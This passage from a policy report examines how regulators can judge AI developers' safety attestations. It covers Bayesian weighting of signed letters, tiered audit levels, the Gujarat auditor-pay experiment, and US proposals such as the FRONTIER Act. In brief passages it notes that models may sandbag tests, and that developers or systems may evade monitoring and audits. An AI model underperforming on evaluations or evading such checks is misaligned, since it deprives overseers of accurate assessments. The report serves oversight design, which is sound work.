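1. Attendance or completion records with names and dates, which she compares with the payroll. These prove who finished the course. Totals are not enough, because 200 completions could include 11 people who have left the company while 11 new employees are missing.
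2. The course material and the time each person spent on it. These prove what the company taught and whether it suited people's jobs. If half the staff finished a 40-minute course in five minutes, they probably clicked through it.
3. The final test, its pass mark and everyone's first score. These prove what people could answer that day. A 100 percent pass rate after unlimited attempts proves very little, and without a test before the course, nobody can tell how much the course added.
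4. Recent work that the inspector picks from a full list, such as an evaluation report or the record of a test that someone stopped. This proves that the company can produce such work, but a colleague or an AI model may have done the difficult part.
5. A scored task for a random sample of staff, whom the inspector chooses herself. This proves what those people can do and lets her estimate what the others can do.

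Completion records are enough to show whether the attestation is true. The other evidence is about whether the training worked, which the company did not claim but many readers would assume.

The sample need not be large. Suppose 20 of the 200 employees cannot do the task. The chance that a random sample of 30 misses all of them is:

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (151/171) ≈ 0.03

So the inspector would have about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one, but she would get only a rough idea of how common the problem is. If 24 of the 30 passed, the true pass rate among all 200 could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 90 percent.

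For office staff, the task might be to check an AI-written summary against its source and mark the errors. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* points out that a novice with AI assistance can produce work that looks like an expert's, so the inspector could set one version with the usual AI tools and another without them. The first shows how well staff do the job under normal conditions, and the second how much they could catch if the tool were wrong.

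A random sample of 30 would include fewer than two of the 12 safety testers on average, so the inspector should test all 12 separately. She could give them an evaluation report with planted mistakes, such as judging a model harmless when a filter had merely blocked its answers, and count how many each tester finds. Two outside experts should score the answers without knowing who wrote them. If each tester also predicts their own score, the inspector can measure how far this team overrates or underrates itself, which she can't learn from studies of teachers or students.

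Under the amended Article 4, a regulator could not treat one employee's low score as a breach, because the company does not have to guarantee any employee's level of AI literacy. But if most of the employees tested failed, the regulator could ask the company why it thought the training suited its staff.

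## Calculating how much weight an attestation deserves

Few regulators have the resources to test the staff behind every letter they receive, so they need at least a rough estimate of how much a letter alone should change their minds. Two short calculations can provide one. Nobody has measured most of the inputs for AI developers, so a regulator has to assume values and then check how much the result depends on them.

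### From a self-rating to a probability

Suppose every developer rates its own safety competence on the same scale, and one company's rating is one standard deviation above the average, which is higher than about 84 percent of the others. To estimate the chance that this company falls below the required standard, the regulator makes three assumptions:

- Skill and self-rating are jointly normal. Both follow a bell curve, and expected skill rises in a straight line with self-rating.
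- The weakest 20 percent of developers are below standard.
- The correlation between skill and self-rating is 0.29, the average that Zell and Krizan found across many kinds of ability.

The calculation then has four steps, with everything measured in standard deviations from the average:

1. The lowest 20 percent of a bell curve lies below −0.84, so a developer is below standard if its skill is less than −0.84.
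2. The company's expected skill is the correlation times its self-rating, or 0.29 × 1 = 0.29.
3. Companies with the same self-rating still differ in skill. Their standard deviation is √(1 − 0.29²) = 0.957.
4. The cut-off is therefore (−0.84 − 0.29) / 0.957 = −1.18 standard deviations from the company's expected skill. About 12 percent of a bell curve lies below that point.

In general, with c for the cut-off, y for the self-rating and Φ for the share of a bell curve below a given point:

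P(below standard) = Φ((c − r × y) / √(1 − r²))

The high self-rating lowers our estimate of the chance that the company is below standard from 20 percent to 12 percent. The table gives the result for other correlations and assumptions about the industry.

| Assumed correlation | If 10% of developers are below standard | If 20% are | If 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (clinicians injecting a model knee) | 14% | 27% | 60% |
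| 0 (no relation) | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.20 (complex tasks) | 7% | 14% | 42% |
| 0.29 (average of all abilities) | 5% | 12% | 38% |
| 0.35 (average after correcting for measurement error) | 4% | 10% | 35% |
| 0.63 (language competence) | 1% | 3% | 21% |

At the more likely correlations between self-rated and actual competence (0.20 or 0.35), a high self-rating is modest evidence of competence. It would be strong evidence if safety teams got feedback as good as language learners get. The regulator's starting assumption about the industry affects the regulator's conclusion more than the choice between the two correlations does.

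A letter that says only "adequate" contains less information than a rating. Suppose the correlation is 0.29 and every developer signs such a letter except the 10 percent with the lowest self-ratings. The chance that a signer is below standard is then about 18 percent, only slightly lower than the original 20 percent. For a developer that does not sign, the chance is about 36 percent.

### Bayes' rule and the signed letter

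The first calculation takes for granted that developers report what they believe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, needs no such assumption. It uses only how often competent and incompetent developers sign, whatever their reasons:

P(competent, given that it signed) = P(competent) × P(signs if competent) / P(signs)

Suppose 80 percent of developers are competent, and 98 percent of the competent ones and 90 percent of the incompetent ones sign the attestation. Out of 1,000 developers, 784 of the 800 competent ones and 180 of the 200 incompetent ones would sign. The share of signers who are competent would be 784 / 964, or about 81 percent.

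The letter has therefore raised the regulator's confidence by about one percentage point. If she told her minister that she was 81 percent confident in a developer because it had attested, she would be attributing to the letter confidence that came almost entirely from her own assumption about the industry.

Suppose instead that an auditor examines all 1,000 developers and passes 95 percent of the competent ones and 20 percent of the incompetent ones. Then 760 competent and 40 incompetent developers pass, so a developer that passes has a 95 percent chance of being competent. The audit is better evidence because incompetent developers find it much harder to pass an audit than to sign a letter. A competent developer is 4.75 times as likely as an incompetent one to pass the audit (95 / 20), but only 1.09 times as likely to sign the letter (98 / 90).

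If the law requires developers to sign in order to stay in the market, that second ratio falls to 1. All 1,000 developers sign, 800 of them are competent, and the regulator's estimate stays at 80 percent. A compulsory letter can still make someone legally responsible for its contents, but signing it is no evidence of competence.

Voluntary statements can lose their value too. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper on AI agents that misstate their confidence, summarises a classic 1982 result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. The more an informed sender's aims differ from the receiver's, the less information the sender's messages carry, until they carry none.

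In a textbook version of Crawford and Sobel's model, developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer wants the regulator to think it is 10 points safer than it is. Exact scores are useless, because the regulator would subtract 10 points from any number and developers would add more to compensate. A developer can credibly report only whether its score is above or below 30. If it says "below", the regulator guesses 15, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", she guesses 65. A developer with a true score of 25 would like her to guess 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it tells the truth. But if developers want to seem 25 or more points safer than they are, no message is credible. A company that wants approval regardless of how safe its model is has even less reason to be accurate.

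The agent in *The Confidence Game* also weighs its reputation against the immediate reward for being trusted. A developer that will send letters for years has a similar reason to be careful, provided someone eventually finds out which letters were wrong.

### Refusals and qualified statements

At the assumed signing rates, 16 competent and 20 incompetent developers refuse to sign. A refusal therefore lowers the regulator's estimate from 80 percent to 44 percent, whereas a signature raised it by only one point. A refusal is informative because it is rare, but its rarity also makes the result sensitive to small changes in the assumed rates. If 5 percent of competent developers refused instead of 2 percent, perhaps because they had cautious lawyers, a refusal would lower the estimate only to 67 percent.

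Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar inference for audits. If a company refuses an auditor access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, with a fair process for settling disagreements. The exception for justified refusals is important because privacy law or export controls can prevent a competent company from sharing some records.

A qualified statement can change a regulator's estimates of both a model's danger and its developer's competence. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. This gave regulators reason to think the model more dangerous, but also some reason to think better of OpenAI's testers, since a weaker team might have reported the same inconclusive results as a pass. A vague hedge such as "we believe our testing is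 broadly adequate" has neither effect, because any developer can easily add it.

### Admissions against the developer's interest

American courts face a similar problem when a witness repeats what someone else said. They usually exclude such evidence, but one exception covers statements that expose the speaker to punishment or loss. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Williamson v. United States* (1994) that even people who are not especially honest tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying.

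The case concerned Reginald Harris, whom police caught driving a car with 19 kilograms of cocaine in the boot. Harris admitted carrying the drugs and said they belonged to Williamson. The Court reasoned that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," so an admission does not make the claims around it more credible. It held that judges must therefore consider each statement in a confession separately.

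A regulator can divide up a developer's announcement in the same way. When OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", it also said that it had significantly strengthened its protections. OpenAI gave something up to make the first claim. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the company had paused the model a month earlier because it triggered safety protocols. The claim about protections deserves only as much belief as it would if OpenAI had announced it separately.

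Four of the justices doubted even Harris's admissions. He had been caught with the drugs, so he had little hope of denying everything successfully, and he shifted the blame to someone else by confessing to a minor role. A developer's admission is likewise weaker evidence of candour if outsiders were about to discover the problem anyway.

Investors seem to distinguish between good and bad news in a similar way. *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts* (Hutton, Miller and Skinner, 2003) examined how the stock market responded to companies' forecasts of their own profits. Bad-news forecasts were always informative to investors, but good-news forecasts were informative only when managers added forward-looking statements that others could verify. This is evidence about what investors believed, and they may have been wrong, but they had a reason to judge carefully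 because their money was at stake.

Bayes' rule shows that an admission can deserve much more weight than a denial. Assume that 20 percent of new models have a given dangerous ability, that developers admit it for half of those models, and that they mistakenly report it for 2 percent of the others. An admission then raises the chance that the ability exists from 20 percent to 86 percent, while a denial lowers it only to 11 percent.

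However, an admission of danger may be good publicity. When Anthropic warned about the hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos, OpenAI's Sam Altman accused it of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. The AI critic Gary Marcus points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation jumped after it called the model too dangerous to release, and that it released the model with added guardrails two months later. Altman runs a competitor, and investors may have been responding to what the model could do. But if developers reported the dangerous ability for 20 percent of harmless models instead of 2 percent, an admission would raise the estimate only to 38 percent. Before giving an admission extra weight, a regulator should find out what the company gave up or spent as a result, such as by delaying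 a release or adding an expensive safeguard.

Even a costly admission is mainly evidence of sincerity. The team may still have measured the ability badly.

### How far the answers depend on the assumptions

The correlations in the first calculation come from individuals with little at stake, and the correlation for safety teams under commercial pressure may be lower. If every company exaggerates equally, the result does not change, because the formula uses only a company's position relative to the others. If weak companies exaggerate more than strong ones, the correlation falls and could even become negative. A regulator with only one letter cannot tell whether its self-rating is above average.

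There are also very few frontier developers. The AI Safety Index graded nine companies, which is too few for a bell curve to describe well. Testing every developer would not settle the starting assumption either. If a regulator tested ten and found two below standard, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 3 to 56 percent.

The signing and passing rates in the second calculation are even less certain, because no one has measured the error rates of AI attestations or audits. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The last column shows the estimate after a passed audit, without counting the letter.

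| Change to the assumptions | Chance of competence after an attestation | After a passed audit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 95% |
| Only 50% of developers are competent | 52% | 83% |
| 95% of developers are competent | 95% | 99% |
| Only half of incompetent developers sign | 89% | 95% |
| The audit passes half of incompetent developers | 81% | 88% |
| The audit passes 90% of incompetent developers | 81% | 81% |

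Signing would become much better evidence if half of the incompetent developers declined, which could happen if they expected a false statement to do them more harm than good. But an audit can be as uninformative as a letter if nearly every developer passes.

An audit could easily pass half of incompetent developers if some of them hide their problems. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit and say that the lower two can find honest errors but are less likely to uncover deliberate deception. If half of incompetent developers hide their problems, and the auditor passes 80 percent of those but only 20 percent of the rest, then half pass overall. At the lowest level, auditors largely accept company statements without checking them. A pass then partly repeats the attestation, and a regulator who counted the two as independent evidence would be too confident.

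In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to quantify their confidence in an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but thought that the attempt could improve the argument. A regulator may also benefit from trying. The figure of 81 percent could be well off, but by working it out she learns that she should spend her time finding out how many incompetent developers would sign rather than studying the tone of the letter.

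### Matching the evidence to the possible harm

An attestation changes the estimate by the same amount whether the product is a meeting scheduler or a frontier model. What differs is how sure the regulator needs to be. One way to decide whether a letter is enough is to estimate what an audit would be worth:

Value of an audit = P(incompetent despite signing) × P(audit catches it) × expected harm if nobody does

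On the original assumptions, the first two terms are 0.19 and 0.8, which multiply to about 0.15. If a scheduler from an incompetent developer would do $100,000 of harm on average, an audit is worth about $15,000, and the regulator should accept the letter if an audit costs more. She should count everyone the tool affects, though, because small harms to millions of users add up.

If an incompetent developer of a frontier model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the amount in California's definition of catastrophic risk, the expected harm is $10 million and an audit is worth about $1.5 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that their most limited kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the next level $1 million or more. On these figures, the limited audit is clearly worth its price. It would still be worth $600,000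 if the chance of disaster were only 0.4 percent, so the regulator does not need to know that chance precisely. This calculation leaves out the cost of delaying competent developers that wrongly fail the audit, about 4 in every 100 developers audited.

Regulators who do not want to put a price on deaths can instead set the highest chance of incompetence they will tolerate, perhaps 20 percent for the scheduler and 1 percent for a model that could do severe harm. The attestation alone leaves a 19 percent chance, which just meets the first limit but is far above the second. One audit leaves a 5 percent chance, also well above the second limit. Two audits with unrelated errors would reduce it to about 1.1 percent, just over the limit. Asking the developer to sign again every quarter would achieve very little, because the same beliefs and incentives would lie behind each signature.

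Brundage and colleagues reason similarly, suggesting cheaper audits where mistakes would do less damage and deeper ones where the risks are more serious or companies have strong incentives to cut corners. They recommend the limited audit as a minimum for frontier AI and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

This calculation depends on knowing how much harm a product could do, and that estimate often also comes from the developer. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider can decide for itself that its system is not high-risk. A frontier developer whose tests missed a dangerous ability would sincerely describe its model as low-risk, and a regulator who believed the description would ask for little evidence about a model that needed close scrutiny.

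## Having an attestation checked by outsiders

How often an audit catches an incompetent developer depends largely on who carries it out, what the auditors can see, how often they return, who picks and pays them, and who reads their report.

### Who does the checking

A private auditor can pay specialists market wages and hire more of them as demand grows. Brundage and colleagues favour a market of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical expertise and speed. However, an auditor with clients has a reason to keep them happy.

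A government institute does not depend on developers' fees, and it can use classified information that a private firm could not. Britain's AI Security Institute has already tested frontier models, although companies decide which ones it sees. But governments have their own interests, especially if they want their country's companies to lead. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at CAISSI, an independent division of the US Commerce Department that works on AI safety, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Outsiders might trust test results less under such an arrangement, even if nobody changes them.

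Members of an industry body know the technology well, and they can agree on common test methods and share the cost of developing them. But they are also the companies that need checking. In its early years, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme expelled no members for falling short.

One idea under discussion is to have private firms carry out the audits under a non-profit standards body, which Brundage and colleagues call an "auditor of auditors". This body would set standards for the firms and could withdraw their accreditation, but the government would have the final say over the standards. The idea is modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

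### What auditors can see, and what they can conclude

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of audit, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ in how much auditors can see and what they can conclude from it.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What an auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model through an interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Our tests found no evidence that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
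| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals; samples of test logs; staff interviews | We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems in areas nobody sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine anything | The company has done no hidden training above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
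| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL measures how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably matters most to a regulator who has a letter vouching for a company's safety competence. An AAL-1 auditor mainly learns about one system, while an AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, reads its records of release decisions, and asks staff how they make those decisions in practice. She can therefore notice if the company reported only its best results. She also checks that the model she examined is the one the company has deployed.

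Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could work at AAL-1 immediately and at AAL-2 by the middle of 2026, if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They suggested 2027 for the two highest levels but called that date uncertain. AAL-4 would require techniques that are not yet practical, such as using a data centre's hardware to prove what the centre has computed. The main use of AAL-4 might be to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

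### How often auditors return

A yearly audit is easy to plan and gives auditors time to examine a company thoroughly. But frontier developers change their models constantly, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The Pentagon's chief information officer made a similar complaint about cybersecurity certificates that last three years.

Auditing every release would solve part of this problem, but it could delay products or rush auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest timing audits by how quickly their subject is likely to change. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, at regular intervals. A new model or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the deployed system in between. Each finding would also state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer held. For example, if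 an auditor approved a model on the assumption that it could not browse the internet, the approval would end when the company added a browser.

### Who chooses and pays: the Gujarat experiment

In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. The company can pick a firm that understands its business, but an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the auditor no longer depends on the company.

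Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The system had safeguards on paper. The board certified the auditors, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

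But the plants chose and paid their auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost about $800. Some auditors presumably invented readings.

The researchers worked with the board on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly placed about half of the plants under a reformed system, which had four parts:

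- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. It ranged from about $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

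The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, which showed how honestly the ordinary auditors were reporting.

Auditors under the old system were not very honest. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from boilers, while the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

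The reform cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system than at the others. The fall came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also influenced the average, and capping the most extreme readings shrank the difference to 0.11–0.14 standard deviations. The evidence that auditors became more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much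 pollution fell.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they could not show how much each contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when their pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. The parts probably depend on each other. A generous fee would achieve little if nobody checked the readings, because the auditor could keep the money and still please the plant's owner. The back-checkers might also have begun to collude with the auditors if the experiment had lasted longer than two years.

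An AI regulator could copy this arrangement. Suppose it collected $1.2 million a year from each of nine frontier developers. It could assign each developer an auditor, pay $1 million for each AAL-2 audit (the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate), and spend the remaining $1.8 million on a second team to repeat some of the auditors' tests.

Back-checks would be harder for AI than for chimney emissions, though. The engineering colleges used the same standard procedures as the auditors, and the law set the emissions limit. Frontier AI testing has no agreed procedures yet, so the regulator would have to choose a method before penalising an auditor for a discrepancy. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, far more than a regulator could now find for frontier AI.

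An auditor new to a frontier developer would need time to learn how it works, and would waste much of that effort if the regulator reassigned her every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Brundage and colleagues are less strict about who pays the auditor at the lower levels, where they would rely on disclosure and, from AAL-2, on waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. From AAL-3 upwards, they say someone other than the developer must pay.

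### Who sees the result

A company will probably be most open with auditors if only its directors read the report, but then the regulator gains nothing. If the regulator also gets the full report, it can act on the findings, as Gujarat's board could. Publication lets customers, insurers and rival experts judge the audit, and makes it harder for a regulator to ignore a bad result. But publication could also show attackers where a model's defences are weak.

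Brundage and colleagues propose sending full reports to company boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or redacted version. A redacted version can still be useful if it names the auditor, the level of assurance and the areas the auditor did not examine. If it leaves out the unexamined areas, a reader could easily mistake a favourable report on one model's cyberattack capabilities for approval of the whole company.

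### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, set up internal controls, bring in outside assessors, and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, 2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

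The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene the board committee that reviews compliance.

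The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow audit with no end date. The deadlines are also in a slightly odd order, because companies may hire auditors a month before they have standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor might use that month to plan, but if she helped write the standards, she would later be judging her own work.

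Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, warns about a similar conflict in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess, what makes assessors independent, or how they should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Schellman sells AI assurance services and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but anyone can check the objection against the accord.

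Even so, the accord goes further than the law in most of the country. It also lets the public check whether each company has hired an auditor by January. A regulator who hears that a developer "has an external auditor" should ask for the contract, which would show the audit's scope, the auditor's access and the end date.

### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

Of the three American states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires outside audits of compliance, and that requirement does not start until January 2028. California's SB 53 allows a large developer to use no outside evaluators as long as it says so. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

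A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it, and its text dates from 22 July 2026. It would create two kinds of outside check. The first would apply to frontier developers that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. Neither party could have a financial interest in the other, although the developer could pay for the audit.

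A developer that faithfully followed a weak framework would pass this kind of compliance audit. For the largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, the bill therefore adds an assessment of whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. Only organisations licensed by the Commerce Department could carry out these assessments, and they would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry.

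The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, much as accuracy bonuses did in Gujarat. The incentive may be weaker than it was there, because a back-check can expose a false pollution reading within weeks, while a bad safety assessment may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

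The bill's standard is also harder to apply than a pollution limit. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to estimate both, and competent verifiers could easily disagree.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. At the end of September, Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation and that Trump still opposed it.

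### Objections to outside audits

Some people who accept that developers should not be the only judges of their own work still doubt that auditors would do better. One practical worry is that too few people are qualified. The Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of cybersecurity assessors, and frontier AI is a newer and more specialised field. Desai points out that auditing it requires both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. Few people are likely to be good at both.

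Firms can form joint teams, and regulators can begin with the few developers whose models could do the most harm. If the law required audits of hundreds of companies at once, many of the auditors would probably do poor work. A regulator would learn more from a small programme with good auditors.

Another objection is that testing methods lag behind the models. Trump made a version of this argument when he said it was "very hard" for outside inspectors to "get into these models". A model might also deliberately underperform in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a good reason to distrust a clean AAL-1 result, but less of an objection to AAL-2, because an auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it described, or released a model over its testers' objections, even if no perfect test exists yet. Immature methods also weaken the developer's own statement, so they give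 regulators little reason to rely on it alone. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods became obsolete.

Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem. In Gujarat, ordinary audits often did more harm than good, and the board considered them so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally and back-checking their work greatly reduced the problem, but neither the accord nor the Illinois law is yet known to include all three measures.

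Some of the organisations whose staff recommend audits could gain work if audits became compulsory. Besides Desai, Brundage's co-authors include staff of Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models, and of UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products. These organisations' expertise is useful for designing audits, but a regulator should give more weight to the Gujarat results, which came from academic economists and were unflattering to the audit industry.

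Developers worry about secrecy, because an auditor with full access to a model could leak it or become an easier target for thieves than the developer. Companies already manage similar risks when they show confidential records to financial auditors or let outside specialists try to break into their networks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

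Governments can also be too secretive. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that smaller AI developers were unhappy about the US government's secrecy over its rules for frontier models. Auditors have good reason to hide individual test questions, because developers could train their models to pass them. But if the standard itself is secret, developers cannot prepare for the audit and the public cannot tell what a pass means.

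Finally, large developers could afford an outside audit more easily than start-ups could. A developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold would spend about $333 million a year on AI, so a $1 million audit would add about 0.3 percent. Even an AAL-3 audit at several million dollars a year would be a small expense for the largest developers. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though their figures rest on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. But a $1 million audit could ruin a start-up with 20 employees, and requiring one of every AI company might mainly benefit the large developers that could afford it.

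## Wording and penalties that make attestations more dependable

Regulators can make an attestation more dependable before anyone audits it by asking for wording that evidence could contradict. Lawmakers can set penalties that exceed what a developer gains from a false statement. Both steps are cheap next to a million-dollar audit, and they make a later audit easier because the auditor starts with definite claims to check.

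### Rewriting a vague attestation

Suppose a developer attests that "our safety team is competent to manage catastrophic risk." No test result could prove this false, because the company can say it meant something else by "competent" or "manage". The regulator returns the attestation and asks what the team did.

A company tells a regulator, "Before release, our safety team tested Model X for the ability to carry out cyberattacks." Even a ten-minute test would make this statement true, so the regulator asks who tested what. The company answers, "From 2 to 20 March, four testers, named in the annex, set version 3.1, with its safety filters off, to break into 50 simulated company networks, with one attempt at each." The regulator can now interview the testers and compare the dates with the computer logs. She needs the version number because developers often keep changing a model after testing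 it, and she needs to know whether the filters were off because a model may refuse to carry out attacks it is capable of.

The result and the threshold come next: "It broke into three. Our framework, published on 10 January, requires extra safeguards at five or more." The date shows that nobody chose the threshold after seeing the result. The regulator can also use the numbers to do her own calculation. If the model's true success rate were 10 percent, exactly the threshold, it would still break into three or fewer of 50 networks about a quarter of the time. She might reasonably ask for more attempts, which she would have had no reason to do if she had been told only that "the model passed".

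So far the company has replaced a claim about competence with claims about a process and a result. To support a claim about competence, it needs an external measure, such as "In February an outside laboratory gave the four testers 20 evaluation reports, each with one planted error, and they found 14." This is less flattering than "competent" but far more informative. Even without such a test, narrower wording may make the company's self-assessment slightly more accurate, since people tend to judge their specific abilities better than their general ones.

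The company then lists the gaps it knows about: "We did not test attacks on industrial equipment, and one tester believes that repeated attempts would have raised the score. We know of no other important gap." The last sentence matters most because it makes the statement false if the company has left out an important gap it knows about.

Finally, the head of safety signs a statement that she has read the logs, and the chief executive signs one that he asked each tester whether they disagreed. Both promise to correct the letter within ten days of learning of an error. Without such a promise, a known error can go uncorrected for months, as MORSE Corp's cybersecurity score did.

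A letter like this can be true and still describe a bad test. The 50 networks may have been too hard or unlike real ones, but an outside expert could now point that out. Some of the details might help attackers, so the annex would have to go to the regulator alone.

### Signing at the top of the form

People usually sign a form after filling it in. For several years, having them sign first seemed to be a much easier way to make their statements more honest. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people cheated less if they signed at the top, supposedly because signing made them think about honesty before they had a chance to lie. The evidence came from two laboratory experiments with 161 participants and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer, in which those who signed first reported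 driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed last. Governments around the world tried to put the idea into practice.

The original team later joined two other researchers to check the finding. Their paper, *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), reports six experiments with 5,794 people, which found no effect. One closely repeated an original laboratory experiment, with 1,235 participants instead of 101. The team also re-examined the insurance data and found that the two groups' average odometer readings had differed by more than 15,000 miles before anyone signed, which would be almost impossible if the 13,000 customers had been assigned at random.

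In August 2021 the blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The journal retracted the 2012 paper on 13 September, according to a co-author on Many Co-Authors' *Living #100*.

Kristal and colleagues tested whether it matters where people sign a form, and they caution that their results provide little evidence on whether signing is better than not signing. It is still discouraging that, in their experiment modelled on a tax form, 56 percent of the comparison group claimed more than they had earned, although the form included a declaration for them to sign that it was correct. The experiment took place in a laboratory, the sums were small, and nobody faced a fine.

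### Making executives sign personally

A signature may have more effect if the signer is personally accountable for it. Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed American company certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have read it and that, as far as they know, it contains no materially false or misleading statement. They also certify that they have evaluated the company's procedures for bringing important information to them, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. Section 906 requires a further certificate, and an executive who wilfully signs a false one can go to prison for up to 20 years.

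The duty to evaluate those procedures may be the most useful part for AI. It makes the executive responsible for finding out whether bad news reaches her, so many companies have lower-level managers sign similar certificates first.

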